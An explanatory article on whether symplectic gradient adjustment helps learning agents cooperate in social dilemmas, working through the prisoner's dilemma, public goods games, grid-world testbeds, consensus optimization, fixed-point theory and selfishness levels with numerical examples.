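# Can symplectic gradient adjustment lead learning agents to cooperate in social dilemmas?

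## Social dilemmas and what happens when several agents learn at once

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all of them do worse than if they had all cooperated. Villages that share a fishery or an irrigation system face one every season. Computer scientists encountered the problem when they began to train several learning agents in the same environment. A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and adjusts its own parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to increase its reward. When each agent pursues its own reward, they often all end up with less than they would have earned by cooperating.

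A single learner typically uses gradient descent to minimize a number called its loss, which can be a reward with its sign flipped. It finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. With several learners, each one's steps change the problem the others are solving, and gradient descent loses its guarantees. Symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA), a method from 2018, corrects every learner's steps so that they settle instead of circling. Whether they settle on cooperation has to be examined in particular games.

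### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives player 1 more in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

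The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times. The argument that defection dominates depends only on the order of the payoffs, which from best to worst are for exploiting the other player, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited. Papers on learning often use negative payoffs. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection; when only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

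When a game is repeated and the players do not know which round is the last, they can reward or punish each other for earlier moves. If they do know, they defect in the last round whatever has happened, so cooperation in the round before cannot be rewarded, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Researchers therefore let the game continue after each round with some probability γ, or discount payoffs by a factor of γ per round, which is mathematically nearly equivalent. The best-known strategy that rewards and punishes is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

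Against an opponent who plays tit-for-tat, with the payoffs in the table, always cooperating earns a discounted total of 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, or 3/(1 − γ). Always defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which is no better than cooperating when γ ≥ 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − γ²), which is no better than cooperating when γ ≥ 2/3. So when γ ≥ 2/3, neither player gains by abandoning tit-for-tat while the other keeps playing it, and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

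Always defecting is still an equilibrium too, because against a player who never cooperates, each cooperative move earns 0 where defection would have earned 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, by the folk theorem, any fraction of mutual cooperation from none to all occurs in some equilibrium of the repeated game. A learning method that always finds an equilibrium may therefore still lead to permanent defection.

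To make the repeated game learnable, Foerster and colleagues restrict players to memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round. Such a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible previous rounds. Always-defect sets all five to 0. Tit-for-tat sets the opening probability to 1 and each of the others to 1 if the opponent just cooperated or 0 if it defected. The restriction limits play less than it seems to, because a player with a good memory-one strategy can in effect force the whole game to be played with memory-one strategies. Each player's expected total payoff is then a smooth function of ten probabilities, five per player, as gradient learning requires.

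The same paper uses two more games. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. The Coin Game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that unfolds over many steps. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where coins of either colour appear. Picking up any coin earns an agent 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents pick up every coin they can, they average zero points.

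### Public goods and commons

The two-player public goods game in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a social dilemma in which players choose how much to cooperate. Each player has a budget and decides how much of it to put into a shared pot, which the host multiplies and splits evenly. With a budget of 1 and a multiplier of 1.5, a player who contributes a₁ while the other contributes a₂ ends with 1 − a₁ + 0.75(a₁ + a₂). Social welfare is the sum of the two payoffs.

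| Who contributes the full budget | Player 1 | Player 2 | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 only | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

For each unit a player contributes, both players receive 0.75. The contributor therefore loses 0.25 per unit, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy.

The two most common testbeds in this literature are Cleanup and Harvest, both grid worlds for five players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets out their rules. In both, an apple is worth 1 point to whoever collects it. Cleanup's apples grow in a field that depends on a distant aquifer. Waste builds up in the aquifer and slows the growth of new apples, which stops once the waste passes a certain level. Each episode starts just past that level. Somebody has to leave the field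 and clean, which earns nothing, while the others collect apples. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers, so the group needs restraint even though each player is tempted to pick quickly. Episodes last 1000 steps, on maps that *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) gives as 25 by 18 cells for Cleanup and 38 by 16 for Harvest. Players see only a window around themselves, and they can fine one another with a beam. In the implementation that Li and colleagues used, the shooter loses 1 point for firing and a player who is hit loses 50.

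In these environments, cooperation and defection are courses of behaviour that a player has to learn, rather than single actions, so researchers call such games sequential social dilemmas. Hughes and colleagues tested whether Cleanup and Harvest fit this description. They trained agents in altered environments where some could not clean (in Cleanup) or could not pick in sparse areas (in Harvest), then plotted the rewards an agent received as a cooperator and as a defector for each number of cooperators among the others. In both games, universal cooperation produced higher rewards than universal defection, but an individual gained by defecting. Newer test suites keep similar resource dynamics. *SocialJax* (2025) includes three layouts of Harvest, and in the open layout apples grow back only if the players leave the last one unpicked.

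All these dilemmas belong to a wider class, mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

### Rewards written by hand

The obvious remedy is to add a hand-designed reward, an extra term that a researcher writes into an agent's reward to encourage cooperation. Hughes and colleagues based theirs on inequity aversion, an idea from behavioural economics. Each agent loses points in proportion to how far the others are ahead of it on average (roughly, envy) and how far it is ahead of them (guilt), with a separate weight on each penalty.

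In the prisoner's dilemma table, an exploiter who gets 5 against 0 is 5 points ahead, so a guilt weight of 0.4 cuts the exploiter's score to 3 and removes the temptation. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a lone cooperator still gets 0 at best. In the grid worlds, the strongest results came with a much lower guilt weight of 0.05 and an envy weight of 5, applied to rewards smoothed over time. Guilt worked better in Cleanup, while envy worked better in Harvest, where it led agents to punish over-pickers. One envious agent among the five was enough to help in Harvest. The baseline of ordinary learners failed in both games.

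Hand-designed rewards can work, and the main objections to them are the labour they take and their lack of generality. Someone has to know the game well enough to guess which reward term will help, and then search for weights. Li and colleagues object that such designs require expertise and domain knowledge and have little theoretical basis. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* automates the search by letting evolution shape the reward. Gradient adjustment could take less work, because it leaves each agent's reward alone and changes only the rule by which the agent learns.

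### Learning as a differentiable game

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) and *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) define most of the common terms needed to discuss learning rules across all these games. In the examples below, player 1 controls the number x and player 2 controls the number y.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
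|---|---|---|
| Differentiable game | Several players, each adjusting its own parameters to lower its own smooth loss, where each loss may depend on everyone's parameters | Player 1's loss is xy, player 2's is −xy |
| Simultaneous gradient, ξ | The vector that stacks each player's gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters | (y, −x) in that game |
| Game Jacobian, J | The matrix of derivatives of ξ with respect to all parameters | Rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in that game |
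| Fixed point | A setting of all parameters at which ξ is zero | (0, 0) in that game |
| Stable fixed point | A fixed point where J is invertible and its symmetric part has no negative eigenvalue | (0, 0) when the losses are x² and y² |
| Strict saddle | A fixed point where J has an eigenvalue with negative real part, so that some direction leads away from it | (0, 0) when both players have the loss xy |
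| Local Nash equilibrium | A setting where no player can lower its loss by a small change to its own parameters alone | (0, 0), again when both have the loss xy |

In plain gradient learning, each player updates its parameters using its own part of ξ and treats the other players' parameters as constant. Together, the parameters change by −αξ at each step, where α is the step size, and learning stops at fixed points.

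Any square matrix J can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a symmetric matrix S = ½(J + Jᵀ), the "symmetric part" in the table, and an antisymmetric matrix A = ½(J − Jᵀ), where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. S acts like ordinary gradient descent, and A produces rotation. SGA's correction, λAᵀξ, uses A but not S.

Stable fixed points and local Nash equilibria overlap, but neither class contains the other. The last two rows of the table describe the same point. When both players have the loss xy and stand at (0, 0), neither can improve alone, because the loss stays at 0 as long as either x or y is 0. But if one moves up and the other moves down, both losses fall without limit. In the 2019 paper, Letcher and colleagues take this as a reason not to aim for Nash equilibria at all. They also give an example of a stable fixed point that is not a local Nash equilibrium, in which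 player 1 has the loss x³ + xy and player 2 has the loss −xy. The origin is stable, yet player 1 can gain by moving to a slightly negative x, where x³ is below zero. They argue that this gain would not last, because the xy terms dominate near the origin.

The analysis uses *local* equilibria because a neural network's loss can have many low points, and gradient methods can find a nearby one but cannot guarantee that it is the lowest. A global Nash equilibrium requires every player's loss to be the lowest possible given the other players' choices.

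A fixed point is unstable if all the eigenvalues of S are negative, so that every direction leads away from it. Unstable points are therefore a special case of strict saddles. The 2018 paper states this correctly, but a sentence in the 2019 paper reverses it, making strict saddles a special case of unstable points.

### Not settling, and settling badly

Return to the first game in the table, with losses xy and −xy. Player 1 wants xy small and player 2 wants it large. The only resting place is the origin, and it counts as a stable fixed point: S is zero, so it has no negative eigenvalue, and J is invertible. Plain gradient learning never gets there. Since ξ = (y, −x), one step of size α takes

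(x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx).

The new squared distance from the origin is

(x − αy)² + (y + αx)² = x² − 2αxy + α²y² + y² + 2αxy + α²x² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²).

The cross terms cancel, and the new squared distance is the old one times 1 + α². That factor exceeds 1 for every step size, so the players spiral outwards from any starting point except the origin. With α = 0.1, they need about 63 steps to complete a lap, and each lap takes them about 37 per cent further from the origin. Smaller steps slow the drift but do not reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle forever at a constant distance. Letcher and colleagues compare this to a frictionless physical system, which conserves its energy.

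Matching pennies has the same structure. If u and v are the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of showing heads differ from one half, their expected payoffs are 4uv and −4uv.

Two plain gradient learners stop contributing in the public goods game. Player 1's loss is −1 + 0.25a₁ − 0.75a₂, so its slope in a₁ is 0.25 everywhere, and player 2's slope in a₂ is the same. If they start with contributions of 0.8 and 0.6, and α = 0.1, each contribution falls by 0.025 per step. Player 2's reaches zero after 24 steps and player 1's after 32. The learners converge without circling, overshooting or drifting, but social welfare falls from 2.7 to 2, a third less than the players could have had.

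The one-shot prisoner's dilemma goes the same way. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is 1 − p + 4q − pq. Its slope in p is −(1 + q), negative for every q, so p falls until it hits zero. (Mutual defection is not strictly a fixed point here, since ξ is not zero there. The learners stop because a probability cannot go below 0.)

Nothing in plain gradient learning indicates that the public goods game is ending badly for the group. The 0.75 by which each player's contribution benefits the other does not appear in ξ, because each player differentiates only its own loss with respect to its own contribution. If that 0.75 were zero, contributions would help nobody and keeping the money would be best for everyone, yet the learners would follow exactly the same path to the same outcome, which is the worst for the group in the original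 game.

Failing to settle and settling on a bad outcome are therefore separate problems, and fixing the first does not necessarily fix the second. Foerster and colleagues saw both in one set of experiments, which trained plain gradient learners 50 times on each game. In repeated matching pennies, the learners kept switching between nearly deterministic strategies, and no run ended at the equilibrium, where each player chooses heads half the time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the learners settled, mostly on defection.

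## Correcting rotation so that learning settles

The best reason to start with stability is that nobody can say whether learners cooperate if they never settle, since a pair that cooperates now may have stopped a hundred steps later. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) introduced SGA to provide this stability in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, and Letcher and colleagues extended the theory the following year. They were mainly interested in generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks in which a generator produces fake data, such as images, and a discriminator tries to tell the fakes from real examples.

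Balduzzi and colleagues list three problems with gradient learning in games. First, it can cycle forever. Second, even when it converges, rotation can require steps so small that convergence is too slow to be useful. Third, because the players have no common loss, one cannot tell from their losses whether training is making progress. SGA addresses the first two.

The approach is attractive for getting agents to cooperate because it needs no hand-designed reward and its mathematics is the same for any number of players. When all players share one loss, a stable fixed point is a local minimum of that loss, so learners that settle there have found an outcome better for everyone than any nearby alternative. A Nash equilibrium need not be a local minimum, as the example in which both players have the loss xy showed.

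### Games without rotation and games with nothing else

Balduzzi and colleagues derive SGA by looking at games in which one half of the split J = S + A is missing.

If A is zero everywhere, J is symmetric and ξ is the gradient of a single function φ. Game theorists call this a potential game and φ its potential. Each player uses only its own loss, but together the players perform gradient descent on φ. For example, if the losses are x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy, then ξ is (2x + 3y, 3x + 2y) and φ is x² + 3xy + y².

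A potential game has no rotation, but learning in it can still diverge. In *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria*, Vater, Foglia and colleagues (2025) use the game just given to correct a claim in the SGA papers that gradient descent always converges in potential games. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, yet if learners start at (t, −t), their distance from it grows by a factor of 1 + α at every step. Moving away does them no harm, because each player's loss at (t, −t) is −2t², which keeps falling as they move out.

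If S is zero everywhere, only rotation is left. Balduzzi and colleagues call this a Hamiltonian game, after the equations that physicists use for systems that conserve energy. The game with losses xy and −xy is one. The conserved quantity is

H = ½‖ξ‖²,

half the squared length of the simultaneous gradient. In any game the gradient of H is Jᵀξ, and in a Hamiltonian game, where J = A, it is Aᵀξ. Its dot product with ξ is

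ξ · Aᵀξ = Aξ · ξ = −Aᵀξ · ξ,

where the last step uses Aᵀ = −A. A number that equals its own negative is zero, so ξ is at right angles to the gradient of H. Players who follow −ξ in tiny steps therefore move along a contour of H without going up or down. In the xy game, H is ½(x² + y²) and the contours are circles around the origin.

This also suggests solving such a game by descent on H instead. If J is invertible and H grows without limit far from the origin, descent on H reaches a stable fixed point.

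Hamiltonian games resemble zero-sum games, in which the players' losses add up to zero, but the two classes differ. For example, a game with losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²) is zero-sum, but it has no rotation and is a potential game with φ = x² − y². The zero-sum property also means little when there are many players, because any game becomes zero-sum if you add a player whose loss is minus the sum of the others'.

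### The adjustment

Most games have both a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. For these games, Balduzzi and colleagues set five requirements that an adjusted update should meet to find stable fixed points.

| Requirement | Condition on the adjusted update | Plain gradient learning | SGA with any λ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the original game | Its dot product with ξ is a positive multiple of ‖ξ‖² | Yes | Yes |
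| Work in potential games | Its dot product with the gradient of φ is a positive multiple of that gradient's squared length | Yes | Yes |
| Work in Hamiltonian games | The same, with H in place of φ | No | Yes |
| Head for stable points | Where S has only positive eigenvalues, it is at least as closely aligned with the gradient of H as ξ is | Yes | Not always |
| Avoid unstable points | Where S has only negative eigenvalues, its angle to the gradient of H is at least as large as that of ξ | Yes | Not always |

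SGA replaces ξ with

ξ + λAᵀξ.

ξ and Aᵀξ are at right angles in every game, because the calculation that showed this used only the antisymmetry of A. The correction therefore adds movement perpendicular to ξ and leaves the movement along ξ unchanged. In a potential game, A is zero, so SGA is the same as plain gradient learning. In a Hamiltonian game, Aᵀξ is the gradient of H, so the players reduce H while they circle.

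In the xy game, ξ = (y, −x) and Aᵀξ = (x, y). Since the players step against the update, the correction sends them straight towards the origin. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, one step takes

(x, y) to (0.9x − 0.1y, 0.9y + 0.1x).

From a start at (1, 1), the distances from the origin develop as follows.

| Steps | Plain gradient learning | SGA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 0.52 |
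| 50 | 1.81 | 0.01 |

In general, each adjusted step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − αλ)² + α², while plain gradient learning multiplies it by 1 + α². The adjusted factor is below 1 whenever α is less than 2λ/(1 + λ²), so with λ = 1 every step size below 1 reduces the distance.

Foglia, Colao and Borzì (2026), in *MultiLRSGA*, write out what the correction means for a single player in a game of any size. In the notation used here, player i adds to its own gradient the term

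(λ/2) Σ (Jⱼᵢᵀ − Jᵢⱼ) ξⱼ,

summed over all other players j. Here ξⱼ is player j's gradient, and Jᵢⱼ is the block of J that records how player i's gradient changes when player j's parameters change. The part with Jᵢⱼ allows for the effect of the others' next steps on player i's gradient, which is also the idea behind LookAhead, one of the methods that anticipate how other players learn. Player i needs the other players' gradients to compute the sum. If one program trains all the players, it can obtain Aᵀξ without ever writing out the matrix, at the cost of two extra passes of backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in neural networks. Foglia and colleagues work on a cheaper, low-rank approximation, and in a small three-player test it converged faster than plain gradient learning and with less oscillation.

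The requirement to agree with the original game applies to the players as a group, so a single player may have to move against its own interest. Take the xy game at x = −1 and y = 0.5. Player 1's loss is xy, so it would gain by lowering x. With λ = 1 its adjusted gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and with α = 0.1 it raises x to −0.95 instead. If y stays the same, player 1's loss rises from −0.5 to −0.475. Letcher and colleagues accept such sacrifices as long as they help learning converge, because they care about reaching a stable point and not about the players' losses as such. A cooperator in a social dilemma also gives something up, but because the others benefit. SGA's formula does not include the direct effect of one player's move on another player's loss.

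### Consensus optimization

Since descent on H solves Hamiltonian games, it is natural to try it in all games. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, had done so a year before SGA. Descent on H alone worked badly in practice, so they added the gradient of H to the ordinary update, which gives

ξ + λJᵀξ.

They named the method consensus optimization because the extra term gives both players the common goal of making ξ small. They proved that it converges locally to local Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, and it stabilized notoriously hard-to-train GANs.

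Outside zero-sum games it can go badly wrong. Letcher and colleagues give an example in which two players share the loss −(c/2)(x² + y²), with c positive. The loss is highest at the origin and falls in every direction, so both players should move outwards. Here ξ = −c(x, y), J is −c times the identity matrix, and the consensus update is

ξ + λJᵀξ = c(λc − 1)(x, y).

With c = 2 and λ = 1, this equals 2(x, y). Stepping against it takes both players to the origin, the worst point in the game for each of them. The same happens whenever λ exceeds 1/c and the steps are small enough.

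H measures only how close ξ is to zero, and ξ is zero at maxima and saddles as well as at minima. The extra term splits into Jᵀξ = Sξ + Aᵀξ. In this game A is zero, so the failure comes entirely from Sξ. SGA leaves out Sξ, so here it reduces to plain gradient learning and correctly moves outwards. Even in potential games where consensus optimization reaches the right point, Sξ can slow it down by enlarging steps in steep directions relative to steps in flat ones.

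### When the adjustment needs to change sign

SGA can also be drawn to a bad point, if rotation around that point is strong. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with the losses

−(ε/2)x² − xy for player 1 and −(ε/2)y² + xy for player 2,

where ε is a small positive number. The origin is unstable, and plain gradient learners spiral slowly away from it. The SGA update is

(λ − ε)(x, y) + (1 + ελ)(−y, x).

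The first term pushes the players outwards if λ is below ε and pulls them inwards if λ is above ε, while the second only rotates them. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, SGA converges to the unstable point for any sufficiently small step size. The correction moves the players towards the centre of the rotation whether or not that centre is a good place to stop.

Their remedy is to let λ be negative where necessary. The sign depends on two dot products that a program can compute during training:

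- ξ · ∇H, where ∇H is the gradient of H. It equals ξᵀSξ, so it is never negative near a stable point where S has only positive eigenvalues, and it is negative near an unstable one.
- Aᵀξ · ∇H, which is positive if a step against Aᵀξ lowers H and negative if it raises H.

The rule gives λ the sign of the product of the two dot products. The correction then turns the players more directly towards a nearby stable point, or further away from a nearby unstable one. This meets the last two requirements in the table. In the example, the first dot product is negative and the second is positive, so λ is negative. With λ = −1 and ε = 0.1, the outward push grows from 0.1 to 1.1 times the distance. Letcher and colleagues apply the same idea to consensus optimization, where the sign of ξ · ∇H alone is enough to avoid unstable points.

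In a Hamiltonian game ξ · ∇H is always zero, so the rule would not determine the sign of λ. The published algorithm therefore divides the product by the number of parameters and adds 0.1 before it takes the sign. The two SGA papers describe this as a weak bias towards stable points, but very close to any fixed point the added 0.1 determines the sign, because both dot products shrink with the square of the distance to the point. λ is then positive whether the point is stable or not. In the example with ε = 0.1, this happens everywhere within about 1.18 of the origin. Players who start further out escape, while those who start inside that circle still converge to the unstable point if the steps are small. A smaller constant shrinks the circle but does not remove it.

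### What the theorems guarantee

In their main theorem, Letcher and colleagues consider a stable fixed point and let κ be the largest eigenvalue of S at that point minus the smallest. If λ lies between 0 and 4/κ, SGA with any sufficiently small step size converges to the point from any start close enough to it, and the error shrinks at least geometrically. If S has eigenvalues 4 and 1, κ is 3 and λ has to be below 4/3. If all the eigenvalues are equal, κ is zero and any positive λ works.

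The bound comes from asking whether the SGA update leads downhill on H. Its dot product with ∇H is

ξᵀSξ + λξᵀASξ + λ‖Aᵀξ‖².

The first and last terms cannot be negative near a stable point where S has no negative eigenvalues. The middle term can be negative if AS and SA differ, but κ limits how much they can differ. When λ is below 4/κ, the other two terms always outweigh the middle one. Convergence then follows from this fact about directions by a standard theorem on repeated maps.

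The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In a game with two parameters, any positive λ makes a stable fixed point attract SGA at small step sizes. Near the point, learning follows the matrix (I + λAᵀ)J, where I is the identity matrix, and converges if the eigenvalues of this matrix have positive real parts. A two-by-two matrix meets this test exactly when its trace and determinant are positive. If a and c are the eigenvalues of S, and ±b are the off-diagonal entries of A, the trace is a + c + 2λb² and the determinant is (1 + λ²b²)(ac + b²). Both are positive at every stable fixed point when λ is positive.

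Vater and colleagues have since added explicit bounds on the parameters. They also prove convergence from any starting point for games with quadratic losses, if S meets certain conditions.

The 2018 paper did not cover saddles, leaving fixed points with mixed eigenvalues to future work. The 2019 paper proves that SGA locally avoids strict saddles when α and λ are small. Close enough to a strict saddle, the starting points that lead to it have a total volume of zero, so players who start at a random point there have zero probability of converging to it. At least one direction leads away from the saddle, and players leave unless their starting point has exactly no component in that direction.

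The printed proof mistakenly writes the update as (I − αJ)ξ, which is not SGA. The argument still holds for the correct update, because at a strict saddle J has an eigenvalue with negative real part, and (I + λAᵀ)J also has one if λ is small enough. The bound on λ depends on the saddle. The unstable origin in the last example is also a strict saddle, and there λ must be below ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily close to zero, no single positive λ is safe in every game. According to the paper, there is no known way to guarantee that SGA avoids strict saddles by choosing the sign of λ alone.

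### Early tests and an independent discovery

The first experiment in the two SGA papers uses the losses ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy, which combine a weak pull towards the origin with a strong rotation. Plain gradient learning converged very slowly with a step size of 0.01, and diverged slowly with 0.032 and quickly with 0.1. SGA converged faster at 0.01, also converged at 0.032, and began to overshoot only at 0.1.

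In this game, ξ points about 84 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent on H, so almost all of each step goes into circling, and plain gradient learning converges only if α is below 2/101, or about 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the SGA update is only 39 degrees off, and the limit on α rises to about 0.11. A larger λ is not always better. With λ = 1, the update points exactly downhill on H, but it is so long that the limit falls back to 2/101.

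Balduzzi and colleagues also compared SGA with optimistic mirror descent, which adds the latest change in the gradient to each step. On a two-player game of the xy type, optimistic mirror descent was faster at its best step sizes but diverged when the step size was below 0.3 or above 1.2, while SGA converged over a wider range of step sizes. On two four-player games, SGA was faster throughout.

One test with neural networks used a small GAN trained to imitate points drawn from 16 separate clusters. Under plain gradient learning, the generator produced points from only a few clusters and later jumped from one to another. With SGA, it learned the whole distribution within 8000 iterations. The sign rule helped slightly, and consensus optimization did about as well as SGA. The 2019 paper adds a test in which a GAN had to learn a cloud of points spread equally in 75 directions. With ordinary training,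 the GAN reproduced the spread in one direction and almost none in the others. With SGA, it reproduced the spread in all 75, with values between 0.6 and 1.5 where the correct value was 1.

These small experiments from 2018 and 2019 support the claim that SGA damps rotation, but none of them involves a social dilemma. Letcher and colleagues themselves thought it unlikely that SGA was the best way to find stable fixed points.

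Gemp and Mahadevan (2018), in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities*, independently arrived at the same correction and called it Crossing-the-Curl. They compare plain gradient learners to someone on a merry-go-round who, to reach the centre, should walk at right angles to the direction of travel. They obtained a stronger result for a narrower case, a simplified GAN with a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator. If the GAN learns the mean of the data first, then the variances and then the covariances, the correction converges with high probability without having to start close to the solution. They also proved that applying the correction to all three at once does not give the properties their guarantee relies on.

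In their experiments on learning a single variance, the correction took 110 steps on average, while plain gradient learning did not succeed within 100,000 steps in any of the 100 trials. With four-dimensional data, the correction succeeded in 68 per cent of trials. They too advise caution, and give an example in which the correction on its own makes an unstable point stable.

### The fixed points stay the same

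A method that changes how players learn could also change where they can come to rest. SGA does not, and Vater and colleagues give a short proof. For any vector v,

‖v + λAᵀv‖² = ‖v‖² + 2λ(v · Aᵀv) + λ²‖Aᵀv‖² = ‖v‖² + λ²‖Aᵀv‖²,

because v · Aᵀv is zero for an antisymmetric matrix. The right-hand side is at least ‖v‖², so v + λAᵀv can be zero only if v is zero. In other words, the matrix I + λAᵀ is always invertible, whatever the size or sign of λ. With ξ in place of v, the SGA update is zero exactly where ξ is zero. SGA therefore keeps every fixed point of plain gradient learning and adds none.

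Consensus optimization has no such guarantee. Mescheder and colleagues have to assume that the corresponding matrix, I + λJᵀ in the notation used here, is invertible. In the example with the shared loss −(c/2)(x² + y²), it is not invertible when λ = 1/c. The update is then zero everywhere, so the players stay where they start. Gemp and Mahadevan found a less extreme case in their simplified GAN. When the data have a standard deviation of 1 and λ = 1, the generator's standard deviation is also 1 at the true solution, but consensus optimization adds a second fixed point where it is about 0.46. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) later acknowledged in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* that consensus optimization can introduce spurious points that attract the learners.

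The proof means that SGA can influence which fixed point the players in a social dilemma reach and how quickly, but the original losses determine which fixed points exist. If mutual cooperation is not a fixed point under plain gradient learning, SGA does not make it one. The proof does not cover players who stop at a boundary where ξ is not zero, as in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

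## Aiming each agent's update at the group's welfare

In the public goods game, each player's slope is 0.25 at every contribution level, so the game Jacobian is zero and so is SGA's correction, λAᵀξ. For any λ, the players therefore reduce their contributions to zero along the same path as plain gradient learners.

Each player's contribution benefits the other by 0.75, but this number appears in neither ξ nor J. Methods that use only ξ and J, such as SGA and consensus optimization, therefore take the same steps however large the benefit is, even though its size can determine which outcome is best for the group. To produce cooperation in such a game, an update must include the effect of each player's choices on the others, and the direct way to include it is through the group objective.

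If every player follows the gradient of the sum of all losses, both players in the public goods game end up contributing their full budgets, because social welfare is 2 + 0.5(a₁ + a₂) and rises by 0.5 for every unit contributed. Welfare then reaches its maximum of 3. Learning also becomes more stable, because the Jacobian is symmetric when all players descend on the same loss, which eliminates rotation. Using the summed loss therefore addresses both failures of plain gradient learning.

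The main objection is that maximizing total welfare can demand extreme sacrifices from some individuals. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* with a healthy person who would have to give a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, saw a milder case in Cleanup. When they trained five agents on the total return, three always collected apples while the other two cleaned and earned nothing.

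### How much weight on the group is enough

Most methods therefore keep each player's own payoff and add some weight on the group's. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask how small that weight can be. They replace each player's payoff by

own payoff + w × social welfare,

and define a game's selfishness level as the smallest w at which some Nash equilibrium, with no randomizing, has the highest possible social welfare.

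In the public goods game, each extra unit contributed lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.25 and raises social welfare by 0.5. The slope of the new payoff is therefore −0.25 + 0.5w, which is zero at w = 0.5. The player contributes nothing when w is below 0.5 and everything when it is above. At exactly 0.5 the player is indifferent, so full contribution is an equilibrium.

In other games, the selfishness level is likewise the largest ratio of a player's gain from deviating from the optimum to the group's resulting loss. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 while the pair's total falls by 1, from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2.

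Researchers write the mixture in several ways, so the same degree of altruism can look large or small depending on the formula. Apt and Schäfer's conversions between the formulas give these thresholds for the two games.

| What each player maximizes | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff + w × social welfare | 0.5 | 2 |
| (1 − w) × own payoff + w × average payoff | 0.5 | 0.8 |
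| (1 − w) × own payoff + w × social welfare | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| (1 − w) × own payoff + w × the other player's payoff | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The last entry equals the guilt weight that removed the temptation to exploit a cooperator in the same game. Unlike guilt, the mixture also stops mutual defection from being an equilibrium. With a weight of 0.4 on the other player's payoff, a player facing a defector scores 0.4 × 5 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

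The level of the public goods game also depends on group size. With n players and a multiplier of c, it is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1). If c stays at 1.5, the level rises from 0.5 for two players to 1.4 for five, because each player gets back less of what they contribute while the group's gain from that contribution stays the same.

Some games have an infinite selfishness level. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each player takes a share s of a resource and receives s × (1 − the total taken). Welfare peaks when the total is one half, and the curve is almost flat near the peak. A player who takes slightly more there does the group almost no harm but gains in proportion to the extra amount, so no finite weight w on welfare removes the incentive to take more. Apt and Schäfer interpret this to mean that no amount of sharing will bring the players to an optimum. That is true of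 the exact optimum, but a small weight is enough to bring two players close to it. With w = 0 they take two thirds of the resource in total and reach 89 per cent of the best possible welfare. With w = 1 they take 0.57 and reach 98 per cent.

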